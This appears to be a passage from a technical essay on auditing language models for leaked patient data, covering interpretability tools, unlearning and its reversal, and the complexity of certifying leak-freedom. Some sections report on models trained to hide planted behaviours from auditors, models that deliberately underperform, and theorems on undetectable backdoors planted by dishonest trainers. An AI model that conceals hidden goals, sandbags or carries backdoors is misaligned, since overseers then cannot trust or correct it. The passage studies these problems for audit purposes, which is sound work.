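In a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and trained each model not to disclose it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time.

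With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as plain text. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

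The individual runs help explain this. Some models were critical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. On one such model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to regulation and criticism of government and so led it to ask about AI policy. An activation oracle helped it succeed in 14, and two black-box tools in 15. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to the format of programming problems, a close clue to the hidden behaviour, but the agent did not work out what to test. Other tools produced so many false leads that the agent abandoned approaches that would have worked.

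People have done better in some of these games. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an earlier experiment. In another, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Anthropic describes the model in the first of these games as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation led it to put chocolate in every recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent descriptions of that model's activations. According to the website Noqta, the agent found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for the alternatives.

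Each of these models had a single behaviour or secret that was deliberately planted. A hospital's model may contain fragments of thousands of letters, and no experiment of this kind has tested whether an auditor could find them.

### What internal evidence adds to an audit

Internal evidence is most practical for directing further testing. If gradient scores single out 50 letters, or a description of the activations mentions a rare illness, the hospital can write prompts aimed at those records. A reply that discloses the data confirms the finding. Sometimes internal evidence also reveals stored information that no prompt has brought out, as the oracle did with the secret word.

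Internal evidence can also explain a leak. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language well before it began writing in it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. A hospital that finds one patient's details in another's letter could investigate the same way to learn whether the details came from the weights or from a document in the context.

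The same methods could help an attacker. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than by prompting. Someone with both the public model and the hospital's version might learn which clinic's letters the hospital's version was trained on.

These tools now run on very large models, but their coverage is still partial. Barez and colleagues date the first use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters to about 2024, and Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8. Barez and colleagues also write that understanding of how models work lags behind what the models can do, that this gap may widen as models grow, and that it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures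 that matter most for safety.

Describing the activation at every token of a long transcript takes too much computation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over neighbouring tokens so that one description could cover several. This helped to reveal invented facts that ran through a whole passage, but the more tokens they averaged, the less often the descriptions revealed a secret word, which was usually readable at only one point. A diagnosis that appears once in a long patient record could be missed in the same way. Even for a single token, a description that recovers 60% to 80% of the variation in an activation leaves out the rest, so if it doesn't mention a diagnosis, that is weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain one.

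## If the data cannot be found inside the model, is it gone?

Suppose Mrs Smith asks the hospital to remove her letters from its model. Staff adjust the weights, run the model on her old letters, and search the activations for signs that it still retains them, but find none. This is weak evidence that the letters are gone, because each search method can miss information that another would detect.

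### What a failed search leaves open

A probe detects only the distinction it was trained to make, at the layer where it was trained. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to separate texts a model had memorized, such as a software licence, from close paraphrases it had not memorized. They tested each probe on texts it had not been trained on. They then changed the open model Mistral-7B to hide the difference from probes at five layers. The probes' accuracy at those layers fell from nearly perfect to between 0.500 and 0.714, but a probe at another layer still scored 0.881. An auditor who checked only the five layers would have missed most of the signal.

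A low score can also be misleading. In a similar experiment on the much smaller Pythia-70M, a new probe at the deepest layer misclassified every test text, for an accuracy of zero. An auditor could mistake that for complete erasure, but reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. Auditors also need to compare this corrected score with chance, because with shuffled labels, the best of five layers of this model still reached 0.929 in about 5% of trials.

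Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use what the probe detects. Rupa and Andy took the direction w that a probe used at the fourth layer of the original Pythia-70M and removed it from the activations:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Here w has length one. At that layer, the probe's advantage over a control fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the memorized texts. Each token kept at least 89% of its probability on average. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal. Some of the signal did not come from memorization, since a network with random weights gave an average advantage of 0.188 across its layers, compared with 0.323 for the trained model.

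A search through the features of a sparse autoencoder also misses any part of the activation that those features fail to reproduce. The written descriptions of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues missed 20% to 40% of the variation. A diagnosis might account for a tiny part of the variation, so that share doesn't measure risk. Barez and colleagues also list identifiability as a theoretical concern about sparse autoencoders. Two different sets of features may reconstruct the same activations equally well, and only one of them might include a feature for the diagnosis.

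Different internal computations can also produce the same behaviour. Rupa and Andy taught a small transformer nine secrets, then trained it to imitate a model that had never learned them. Its probability of reciting a secret fell to about 0.003%, with almost no loss of general ability. A probe still scored 0.922 on the retrained model, compared with 0.661 at the best layer of the model it imitated. The retrained model would have passed a test for forgetting based on its outputs, but its activations still differed from those of a model that had never learned the secrets.

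### Retraining without the data

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used. It is a good practical test of these methods because there is a right answer to compare with, which is the model the hospital would have had without training on Mrs Smith's letters.

Exact unlearning produces that model directly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, defines exact unlearning as retraining only on the data to be kept. The letters cannot influence the new weights because the training never uses them, so nobody has to search the weights afterwards.

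Retraining without Mrs Smith's letters is realistic for the hospital. If it fine-tuned with LoRA, it can delete the LoRA file and train a new one from the public model, leaving out her letters. If each monthly update started from the previous version, it would have to repeat every update since her first letter. Retraining would be much harder for the developer of the public model, because the original training used far more data and computation.

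If developers plan for deletion, they can reduce the retraining it requires. One approach is to divide the data into shards and train a separate model on each, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one model. With more shards, each deletion requires less retraining, but the developer has more models to train and maintain.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps an exact log of training. To delete a record, the software returns to a saved copy of the model from before the record first appeared and repeats the rest of the training without it. The method reproduced the intended result bit for bit on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but only in a fixed hardware and software environment.

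The saving depends on where the deleted records fall in the training order. If k records are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the first appears, on average, after 1/(k + 1) of the training. The developer then has to repeat the remaining k/(k + 1), which is half the training for one record and 91% for ten. If training makes several passes over the data, every record appears in the first pass, so the saving is even smaller.

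Retraining a model without particular records removes their influence, but other records may contain the same information. For example, a model retrained without Mrs Smith's letters could still disclose her illness if her sister's letters mention it.

Deletion can also reveal what was deleted. *TRACE* (2026) compares the models from before and after a deletion and tries to reconstruct the removed text. It recovered 5% of the removed samples word for word when the second model had been retrained without them. When an approximate deletion method was used instead, it recovered 51% with access to the weights and 27.5% without. The hospital should delete old versions of its model, including backups, because an attacker needs one to make the comparison.

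### Adjusting a finished model

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and tries to undo the effect of the data. A common method, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

λ × L(data to keep) − L(data to forget)

where L is the prediction error and λ sets the balance. Training then makes the model worse at predicting Mrs Smith's letters and tries to keep it good at the rest. Leaving out the first term gives gradient ascent, which can ruin the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler alternative that treats the text to be forgotten as a reply the model should avoid. Other methods teach the model to answer "I don't know" or push its activations towards random values.

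These methods all take much less computation than retraining a large model, but none is guaranteed by design to remove the data. Developers therefore have to test whether the data is gone, usually by checking whether the model still produces it.

### Forgotten text that comes back

Many operators save memory by quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that this rounding alone could restore much of what a model had supposedly forgotten. In one example, retention of that knowledge returned to about 89%.

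*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Rounding to N bits divides the range of the weights into 2^N intervals, each of width

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N

and gives every weight in an interval the same value. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and unlearning moved each of them by 0.01. With 4 bits, the intervals are 0.125 wide, so only about 8% of evenly spread weights would cross into another interval. The other 92% would round to the same values as before the unlearning. With 8 bits, the intervals are narrower than 0.01, so every weight would end up in a different one.

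Whether rounding the weights brings back forgotten data also depends on how the operator deploys the model. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested several unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using LoRA as the hospital probably would. The model had to forget 400 questions and answers about invented authors. After unlearning with gradient ascent, simulated 4-bit rounding of the weights raised accuracy on that data from 2.8% to 26.2%. After gradient difference, it raised accuracy from 0.8% to 15.1%. Accuracy on the data to be kept hardly changed. When the LoRA weights were merged into the main model before 4-bit rounding, the forgotten answers did not return.

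Khan and Sohel also call 8-bit rounding harmless, but their evidence is weak. They base the claim on accuracy on the forgotten data, which was zero after rounding for every method, even those that had left it at about 60% before. The rounding may have damaged those models, or the measurement may be at fault.

Light further training can also bring knowledge back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested this on models that had been made to forget hazardous facts about biology and computer security. Modest retraining raised accuracy on those facts by 27 percentage points after one unlearning method and by 30 after a variant of it. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities.

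The new training data does not have to contain the forgotten facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten invented authors and checked whether it could still give their full names. They then trained it further on one of two sets of harmless questions. One set was about other details of the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other was about the full names of different authors, in the same format as the forgotten questions.

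Training on the second set restored far more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored none, even after many steps, whereas training on questions in the same format about other authors restored names within a few steps. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the repeated wording around each name, such as "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names themselves less. Training on other authors restored that wording, and the forgotten names returned with it.

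This is a serious problem for the hospital because its monthly updates use new letters in the same format as the old ones. A routine update could restore Mrs Smith's details even if none of the new letters mention her. The hospital would have to repeat its deletion tests after every update, running the model at the same precision it uses on the wards.

### Methods that resist recovery

Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by paraphrasing the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, none of the names returned during further training. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, averaging a score of 0.31 on the data to be kept, compared with 0.16 without paraphrasing. The hospital could try this with its letters, though paraphrasing long clinical text without introducing errors would be harder than rewording short questions.

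Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, offer a more general explanation of why forgotten knowledge returns. They analysed a model's activations on the text to be forgotten and ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. The top directions mostly encoded common words and broad topics. In texts about dangerous biology, for example, they corresponded to words such as "the" and "virus", while lower-ranked directions responded to particular laboratory techniques. Standard unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of the weight changes analysed in the top 50 directions. An attacker's retraining put 34% in the same directions, so it could easily undo the unlearning.

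Sondej and colleagues' method, RepSelect, suppresses the top directions before it changes the weights, so only about 6% of the analysed change remains in those directions. They then retrained the models on related text for ten passes. After this retraining, the drop in the probability of correct answers, relative to the original model, was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best earlier method. The tests included facts about real people, and an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked did no better. But the ratio can be large when the earlier methods achieved almost nothing, and a lower probability does not show that the facts are gone.

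Sondej and colleagues avoided benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning, because such facts may be easier to remove than those learned in the original training. The hospital's letters entered the model by fine-tuning, so those benchmarks may be closer to the hospital's case.

Other new methods resist rounding. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for word-for-word memorization after 4-bit rounding was only 0.87 on a set of books, almost unchanged, and 5.79 on news articles, up from 1.10. However, the score for knowledge of the news articles' content rose by 9.43, to 28.80, so a model may stop reciting a text but still answer questions about it.

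Making forgotten data hard to recover can also destroy knowledge the model should keep. Khan and Sohel's method kept accuracy on the forgotten data below 5% after rounding, but it also reduced accuracy on the data to be kept to about 4.5%, compared with 52% after gradient ascent. The forgotten data was hard to recover mainly because the model had lost almost everything it learned from that data set.

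### Forgotten by which measure?

A model can pass a deletion test and still output the deleted text when given a different prompt. Che and colleagues planted two copies of secret text in each of two models. Each model produced the first copy when prompted with the start of the document containing it, as in a standard extraction test. It produced the second copy only after an unrelated prompt. They then ran an unlearning method until the text counted as forgotten under a standard verifier that checks the model's output.

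The verifier passed both copies in all four runs. Before the unlearning, Pythia had produced the first copy in 92% of attempts and Qwen in 83%. Afterwards, the results were:

| Model and method | First copy recovered | Second copy recovered | Perplexity on kept data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, NPO | 2% | 81% | 22.5 to 28.4 |
| Pythia, gradient difference | 4% | 100% | 22.5 to 42.8 |
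| Qwen, NPO | 12% | 100% | 21.3 to 21.8 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 8% | 100% | 21.3 to 60.2 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so gradient difference also considerably damaged the models' other abilities. The second copy survived because the data to be kept still included the documents the model had learned it from, so the unlearning method preserved that copy while removing the other.

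The experiment required control over the training, and it does not show how often such copies arise by accident. Still, a hospital could make the same mistake without any deception if it deleted Mrs Smith's letters but kept her sister's. Training on the kept data would help preserve any information about Mrs Smith that her sister's letters contain. Che and colleagues distinguish deleting a record, which removes the influence of one document, from erasing content, which makes the information unrecoverable from any source. Mrs Smith probably wants the information about her erased, but the hospital may have deleted only her records.

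They conclude that a claim of forgetting has meaning only relative to a measure. Let m be a measurement of a model, such as how often it completes a letter or how accurately a probe recognises one. A model has forgotten the letters relative to m if

m(model after unlearning) ≈ m(model retrained without the letters)

The choice of m matters because a method can satisfy this for one measure and fail for another. Rupa and Andy's imitation model no longer revealed its secrets in its outputs, but their probe could still detect them. The hospital should therefore state which measure it used and what a model that never saw the letters would score on it.

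Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, built such a comparison into an internal test. They used three models: the original, one retrained without the data, and the unlearned one. At each layer, they copied activations from the retrained model into the original and measured how much the log-probability of a forgotten fact fell. They then did the same with activations from the unlearned model. The score for a layer is

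erased share = fall with the unlearned model / fall with the retrained model

limited to between 0 and 1. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to layers where the retrained model made a larger difference.

In one example, the fall at layer 13 was 1.299 with the retrained model and 0.299 with the unlearned one, so the erased share was 0.23. The overall score was 0.209, which suggests the fact was mostly intact. The erased score from the logit lens was 0.801 for the same fact. Unlearning had changed the form of the activations too much for the model's final step to decode them directly, but the original model's later layers could still use them.

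Forgetting also varied by question type within a single model. Lee and colleagues tested a model that had learned to answer "I don't know". Its average score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for every other type, including people's names. An average over all questions would hide this difference.

The test needs a model retrained without the data, but a hospital that had such a model could use it instead of an unlearned one. Without the retrained model, the rest of the procedure still ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994). This would help the hospital choose between unlearning methods, but the ranking has no reference point for complete erasure, so even the best-ranked model might still contain most of the data.

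### What a dishonest trainer could hide

We have assumed so far that the hospital is honest about its training, but a regulator may not be able to assume this. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, warns that even training logs can be forged. Different training texts can change the weights in almost the same way, so a dishonest provider could submit a log that omits Mrs Smith's letters but still appears to produce the model trained on them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, suitable substitute texts are extremely unlikely to turn up by chance. Someone who deliberately constructs them might still succeed.

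Theory sets a more general limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied a dishonest trainer who is hired to produce a classifier, such as one that approves loans. The trainer keeps a secret key that makes it possible to reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. It is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

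| Pr[T(honest model) = 1] − Pr[T(backdoored model) = 1] | is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of that size.

The first theorem applies to any classifier and covers testers who can only query the model. If secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can forge without the secret key, an efficient tester cannot find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) puts the assumption in its most basic form, requiring only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

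In the second theorem, the tester also has the weights and the training data, but the theorem covers only two simple kinds of network. One kind computes random wave-shaped functions of the input and learns how to combine them. The other has a single hidden layer with random weights. In both cases, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data and manipulates only the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain problems cannot be solved efficiently, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice or finding a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

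Later work extended the theorem to more models, under stronger assumptions. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, allow any training method, provided the developer then obfuscates the model by rewriting its code to be very hard to understand. They assume that a powerful form of this, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. Their result for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. They describe the constructions as purely theoretical, and the result does not cover models released without obfuscation. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* aims at a stronger form of concealment, in which even unlimited computing power would not help a tester who has the weights find the backdoor.

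These theorems concern hidden changes to a model's behaviour rather than stored patient records. But they show that, under the stated assumptions, an auditor has no efficient test that accepts honestly trained models and reliably rejects every model with hidden behaviour. For the simple networks in the second theorem, this holds even if the auditor can see the weights. The difficulty of telling these models apart is separate from that of checking every prompt, which would remain even if all trainers were honest.

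Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that do not depend on detection. A trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The random numbers would also have to come from a trusted source, since manipulating them is enough to plant the backdoor in the second theorem. Further training is less reliable, because a backdoor of the first kind can survive it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies verified computation to unlearning, so that a provider can prove it ran a deletion procedure. Such a proof would help a regulator who does not trust the hospital. But if the procedure is approximate, proof that it ran does not show that the data is gone.

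### Evidence about honestly trained models

Most models are not built to deceive an auditor. The hospital knows how it fine-tuned its model, and nobody there designed the model to hide Mrs Smith's letters. For such a model, internal evidence can change an auditor's estimate of how likely it is that a deletion worked, but it cannot prove that it did.

Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of erasure after a pass = odds before × P(pass if erased) / P(pass if not erased)

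Suppose 90% of successful deletions pass an internal test and only 10% of failed ones do. If the hospital initially thinks success and failure are equally likely, a pass raises the probability of success from 50% to 90%. But if a dishonest trainer can make 90% of failed deletions pass too, a pass leaves the probability at 50%. The theorems are about the dishonest trainer, so they are not a good reason to ignore internal evidence about a model whose history is known.

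Lee and colleagues provide the best support for this reply. They applied their internal test to 30 models trained on the data in question and 30 trained without it. The test separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971, only slightly better than the 0.947 of the best output-based test. Its larger advantage was stability. After one pass of further training on the forgotten data, the internal test scored 0.900 on a scale where 1 is best, while that output-based test scored 0.234. This stability would benefit a hospital that updates its model every month.

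*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* also found a rank correlation of 0.65 across 11 models between an internal measure and how much forgotten knowledge returned. This is weaker support than it looks, because some of the models had barely changed during unlearning. They had little knowledge to regain, and that alone would produce part of the correlation.

The success rates in such a calculation have to come from models like the one being audited. Lee and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters and short facts about invented authors, and they caution against treating a good score as an absolute guarantee. The rates could be different for long clinical letters in a model with nine billion parameters. Unlearning can also fail without any intent to deceive, since forgotten names and answers returned after rounding or retraining in models that had been through ordinary unlearning.

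Internal evidence is more useful for showing that a deletion failed than for showing that it worked. If activations from the unlearned model still let the original model produce Mrs Smith's diagnosis, and activations from a retrained model do not, the hospital has good reason to think that the deletion failed. If the letters came from its own fine-tuning data, the hospital can then retrain without them. It cannot do this for text that the public model memorized before the hospital downloaded it, because it has neither the original training data nor a version of the model trained without that text. In that case, it would have to rely on approximate unlearning and imperfect tests, or choose a different model.

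## How hard is it to prove that no prompt causes a leak?

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different prompts of twenty tokens. A trillion computers each testing a trillion prompts a second would need about 10⁷⁶ seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

Feng and Stiller show that an auditor who sees only the replies must test every prompt, because the last one could leak. A proof about this many prompts therefore has to use the model's structure, meaning its weights and how it computes with them. Such a proof can be short. For example, if a program's code never reads a secret, inspecting the code once is enough to show that no input can make the program leak it.

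### The problem in exact terms

For Feng and Stiller, certifying a model means proving the guarantee described earlier, that q(p) ≤ τ for every prompt p in the domain. The model M and the judge J are complete programs that run quickly on any single input, so the difficulty comes from the number of inputs. Random decoding uses a string r of m random bits, so the leak probability is a share of those strings:

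q(p) = (number of strings r with J(M(p; r)) = 1) / 2ᵐ

If decoding is deterministic, there are no random bits and q(p) is either 0 or 1.

### Finding a leak and ruling one out

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A completed sudoku is such a proof, since it is much easier to check than to find. "Can this model leak?" is in NP because a leaking prompt, together with the random bits the model used, proves that the answer is yes. The class co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this model free of leaks?" is in co-NP because the same prompt and random bits prove that the answer is no.

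Feng and Stiller prove that finding a leak is NP-complete and that certifying a complete absence of leaks is co-NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it quickly, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP quickly. Co-NP-completeness is defined the same way for co-NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this is unproved.

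The co-NP result also limits what proof a developer could give a regulator. If every leak-free model had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most researchers doubt. Some leak-free models may therefore have no such certificate, in which case even a developer who knew everything about the model could not provide one.

The proof turns logical formulas into models. Imagine a ward form with three boxes, a, b and c, and a model that replies with Mrs Smith's diagnosis exactly when the boxes satisfy

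(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

Each bracket is a clause. If a ticked box counts as 1 and an empty one as 0, a small network can test the clauses with three units:

a + b ≥ 1

c − a ≥ 0

−b − c ≥ −1

A fourth unit checks whether all three tests succeed, and the model outputs the diagnosis only if they do. Ticking only a and c satisfies every clause, and so does ticking only b. The other six ways of filling in the form do not leak the diagnosis.

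If we add two clauses, (not a or b) and (a or c), the model can no longer leak, and the proof is short. Whether a is ticked or empty, b and c must both be ticked, which violates the third clause.

With 300 boxes, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to fill in the form, and there may be no such short argument. We can turn any formula into a model this way, so a tool that quickly certified every model would also quickly decide whether any given formula has a solution. That problem is NP-complete when clauses can have three parts, though a fast method exists when they have two, as in the ward form.

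Certifying a transformer is still co-NP-complete when its weights stay the same for every formula. Feng and Stiller show this with a transformer that reads the formula from the start of the prompt, while the attacker chooses the rest. The hospital's software similarly puts fixed instructions before whatever the user types. But the transformer in the proof is an idealised design, and nobody has shown that a trained model contains anything like it.

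### Why random replies make it harder

Suppose the user controls only boxes a and b, and a coin toss during decoding sets c. If the user ticks a alone, the model leaks when c is ticked, so the leak probability is 1/2. Ticking b alone also gives 1/2, and the other two choices give zero. The model can leak, yet it satisfies a guarantee with τ = 1/2.

With 300 coin tosses, one leaking reply no longer shows that a prompt exceeds the limit, and someone would have to establish what share of the 2³⁰⁰ outcomes leak. Feng and Stiller prove that even for one given prompt, deciding whether the leak probability exceeds a fixed limit between 0 and 1 is complete for PP, a class of problems about whether a majority of cases have some property. Certifying that every prompt stays within the limit is complete for co-NP^PP, a class in which a checker could quickly confirm every "no" answer if it had instant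 access to a perfect counting service. Even with instant counting, the auditor would still face the problem of covering every prompt.

If the allowed probability of a leak is exactly zero, there is no need to count leaking outcomes, because a single one violates the limit. However, a model usually can't meet that limit when decoding samples from all tokens.

The counting difficulty applies to exact limits. If the auditor knows that a prompt's leak probability is at least 0.01 above or below the limit, they can determine which by running the prompt 10,000 times, with less than a 14% chance of error. Repeating the test reduces the error further, but the result still applies only to that prompt.

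The difficulty also depends on the decoding rule. Some models use randomness only once, to choose a final answer from a table of probabilities. The auditor can then add up the probabilities of the leaking answers, which puts certification back in co-NP. A chat model usually draws each token at random and uses it to compute the next. Feng and Stiller construct a transformer of this kind for which certification keeps the full counting difficulty, even though the model samples only from the most probable tokens at each step. The hospital's model would be easier to analyse if it always took the most probable token.

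### Attention models with a fast proof

For some very simple attention models, an auditor can cover every prompt without testing them one by one. Consider a model with a single attention head, meaning one copy of the attention step. The head gives the token at position i a positive weight bᵢ and a value vᵢ, then computes the weighted average. Suppose the model leaks if the average is above 0.7:

(sum of bᵢvᵢ) / (sum of bᵢ) > 0.7

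Multiplying both sides by the sum of the weights and rearranging gives

sum of bᵢ(vᵢ − 0.7) > 0

Each token now contributes a separate amount, so the most dangerous prompt has the token with the largest amount for each position. With 20 positions and 100,000 possible tokens, the auditor can cover all 10¹⁰⁰ prompts by comparing two million amounts. If the largest amounts for each position add up to zero or less, no prompt can cause a leak.

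Feng and Stiller extend this method to models with earlier layers, provided that those layers combine only nearby tokens. With D − 1 such layers, each covering a window of w tokens, the amount at each position depends on at most

R = 1 + (D − 1)(w − 1)

tokens. The method then has to consider every possible run of R tokens. It takes polynomial time if the vocabulary is fixed and R grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. Two local layers with windows of three tokens give R = 5. A model that read single letters from a 26-letter alphabet would have about 12 million possible runs, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10²⁵. The method would therefore be impractical for a normal vocabulary even in this favourable case.

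Small additions to the model remove the guarantee of a fast method. With two heads, the auditor must maximise a sum of two averages, which no longer splits into separate amounts, and exact certification becomes co-NP-complete. The hardness proof relies on differences between safe and leaking prompts that can be extremely small. If the number of heads is fixed and the differences are reasonably large, a polynomial-time method still exists.

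Two layers that attend to the whole prompt are harder to audit, even with one head each and reasonably large differences. To prove this, Feng and Stiller use the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that many of its links connect the groups. The prompt assigns each point to a group. The first layer computes whether each link crosses between the groups, and the second adds up the results. Moving a point to the other group can make one link cross and stop another from crossing, so the auditor can no longer choose the worst token at each position separately.

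The hospital's model is far more complex than the models the fast method can handle. That method requires a choice between two output tokens and no multi-layer perceptron step after the final head. Modern language models have dozens of layers with many heads, and a multi-layer perceptron step follows each attention step. But the hardness results apply to whole families of models whose weights can be chosen freely, so a proof may still be easier for one trained model if its weights have some helpful structure.

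### A guarantee that needs no judge

All of these proofs need a judge that can recognise a leak. Non-interference avoids this by requiring that the secret make no difference to the output. For a network N with a public and a secret part in its input, the requirement is

N(public, secret₁) = N(public, secret₂)

for every public part and every pair of secrets. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding this is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero.

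To check the property, an auditor can make two copies of the network, give them the same public input and different secrets, and ask whether their outputs ever differ. One difference is a quick proof of failure, so the problem is in co-NP. For the hardness proof, Wurm turns a formula with m clauses into a network that computes

max(0, number of satisfied clauses − (m − 1))

at every yes-or-no input. For the three-clause ward form, the output is 1 if the boxes satisfy all the clauses and 0 otherwise. If a formula has no solution, the output is always 0. When every input is secret, the network therefore has non-interference exactly when the formula has no solution. The network also accepts fractional inputs, but these never produce a higher output than the yes-or-no values they round to.

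Attention multiplies activations by each other, so transformers are not ReLU networks and this theorem does not apply to the hospital's model. Non-interference is also limited to secrets in the input. If the model memorized Mrs Smith's letter during training, the letter is in the weights, and comparing two inputs cannot show whether it affects the output.

Wurm argues that exact non-interference is the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret was correlated with anything in the training data, the network will fail to meet it, usually by a margin too small to matter. Suppose the context contains the records of Mrs Smith and another patient, and changing Mrs Smith's diagnosis raises the probability of one word in the other patient's letter from 0.300000 to 0.300001. The model fails the exact test, even though the letter tells a reader almost nothing about Mrs Smith.

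Wurm's alternative compares two groups of inputs, such as records with and without an HIV diagnosis, and allows a tolerance δ. Every output from either group must be within δ of some output from the other. The smallest tolerance that works is essentially the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of outputs. The condition has the form "for every record, there is another record", which places the problem of checking it in a complexity class one level above co-NP. Wurm conjectures that the problem is among the hardest in that class.

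This definition has a weakness for patient data because it compares only which outputs are possible, not how often they occur. Suppose 99% of patients with HIV get letter A and 1% get letter B, while the proportions are reversed for everyone else. Both groups can get both letters, so the distance is zero, even though letter A is strong evidence of HIV.

A more direct alternative would change only the secret in each record and require every number in the output to change by at most δ. This is a single "for every" condition, so it is in co-NP for ReLU networks by Wurm's general result about such conditions, like the exact version. The hospital would still have to choose δ, and small differences could add up over many words and letters.

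### Worst cases and ordinary cases

These theorems show that no fast method is likely to work for every model, but a particular model may still be easy to check. Feng and Stiller ran a standard solver on 404 logical formulas. It decided 358 of them within one million conflicts (dead ends in the search) and all but two within 300 million. Random formulas with 200 variables have about 10⁶⁰ possible assignments, yet the solver needed a median of about 18,700 conflicts.

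Size alone also doesn't predict difficulty well. In a separate set of random 200-variable formulas, those with 4 to 4.5 clauses per variable typically took about 440 times as many conflicts to solve as those with 3 to 3.5.

All 44 formulas that needed the higher limit had no solution. In the ward-form construction, they correspond to models that never leak. An auditor whose tool ran out of time on such a model would have found no leak, but would not have proved that none exists.

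One of the slow formulas states that 13 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 12. The solver needed about 27 million conflicts to refute it, although a person can do so by counting. Proof methods that can represent counting also have short refutations of it, so a problem that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

Wurm cites a result showing that, for ReLU networks, the problem's hardness does not depend on precisely chosen weights. Even after random noise is added to every weight, no method that always gives the right answer runs in polynomial time on average, under a standard assumption. This limit does not apply to a tool that may answer "don't know". Such a tool could still certify the hospital's model if the model has structure the tool can use.

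The recent refutation of the exponential time hypothesis makes little practical difference here. The hypothesis held that solving formulas with three-part clauses takes time exponential in the number of variables. Feng and Stiller relied on it for one result, about how fast certification time must grow with R. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic also produced one. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results based on the hypothesis survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older, weaker conjecture. Under that conjecture, the paper's rule still excludes certification in time 2^(R^(1−ε)), apart from polynomial factors, for any fixed ε above zero. The NP and co-NP results never depended on either conjecture.

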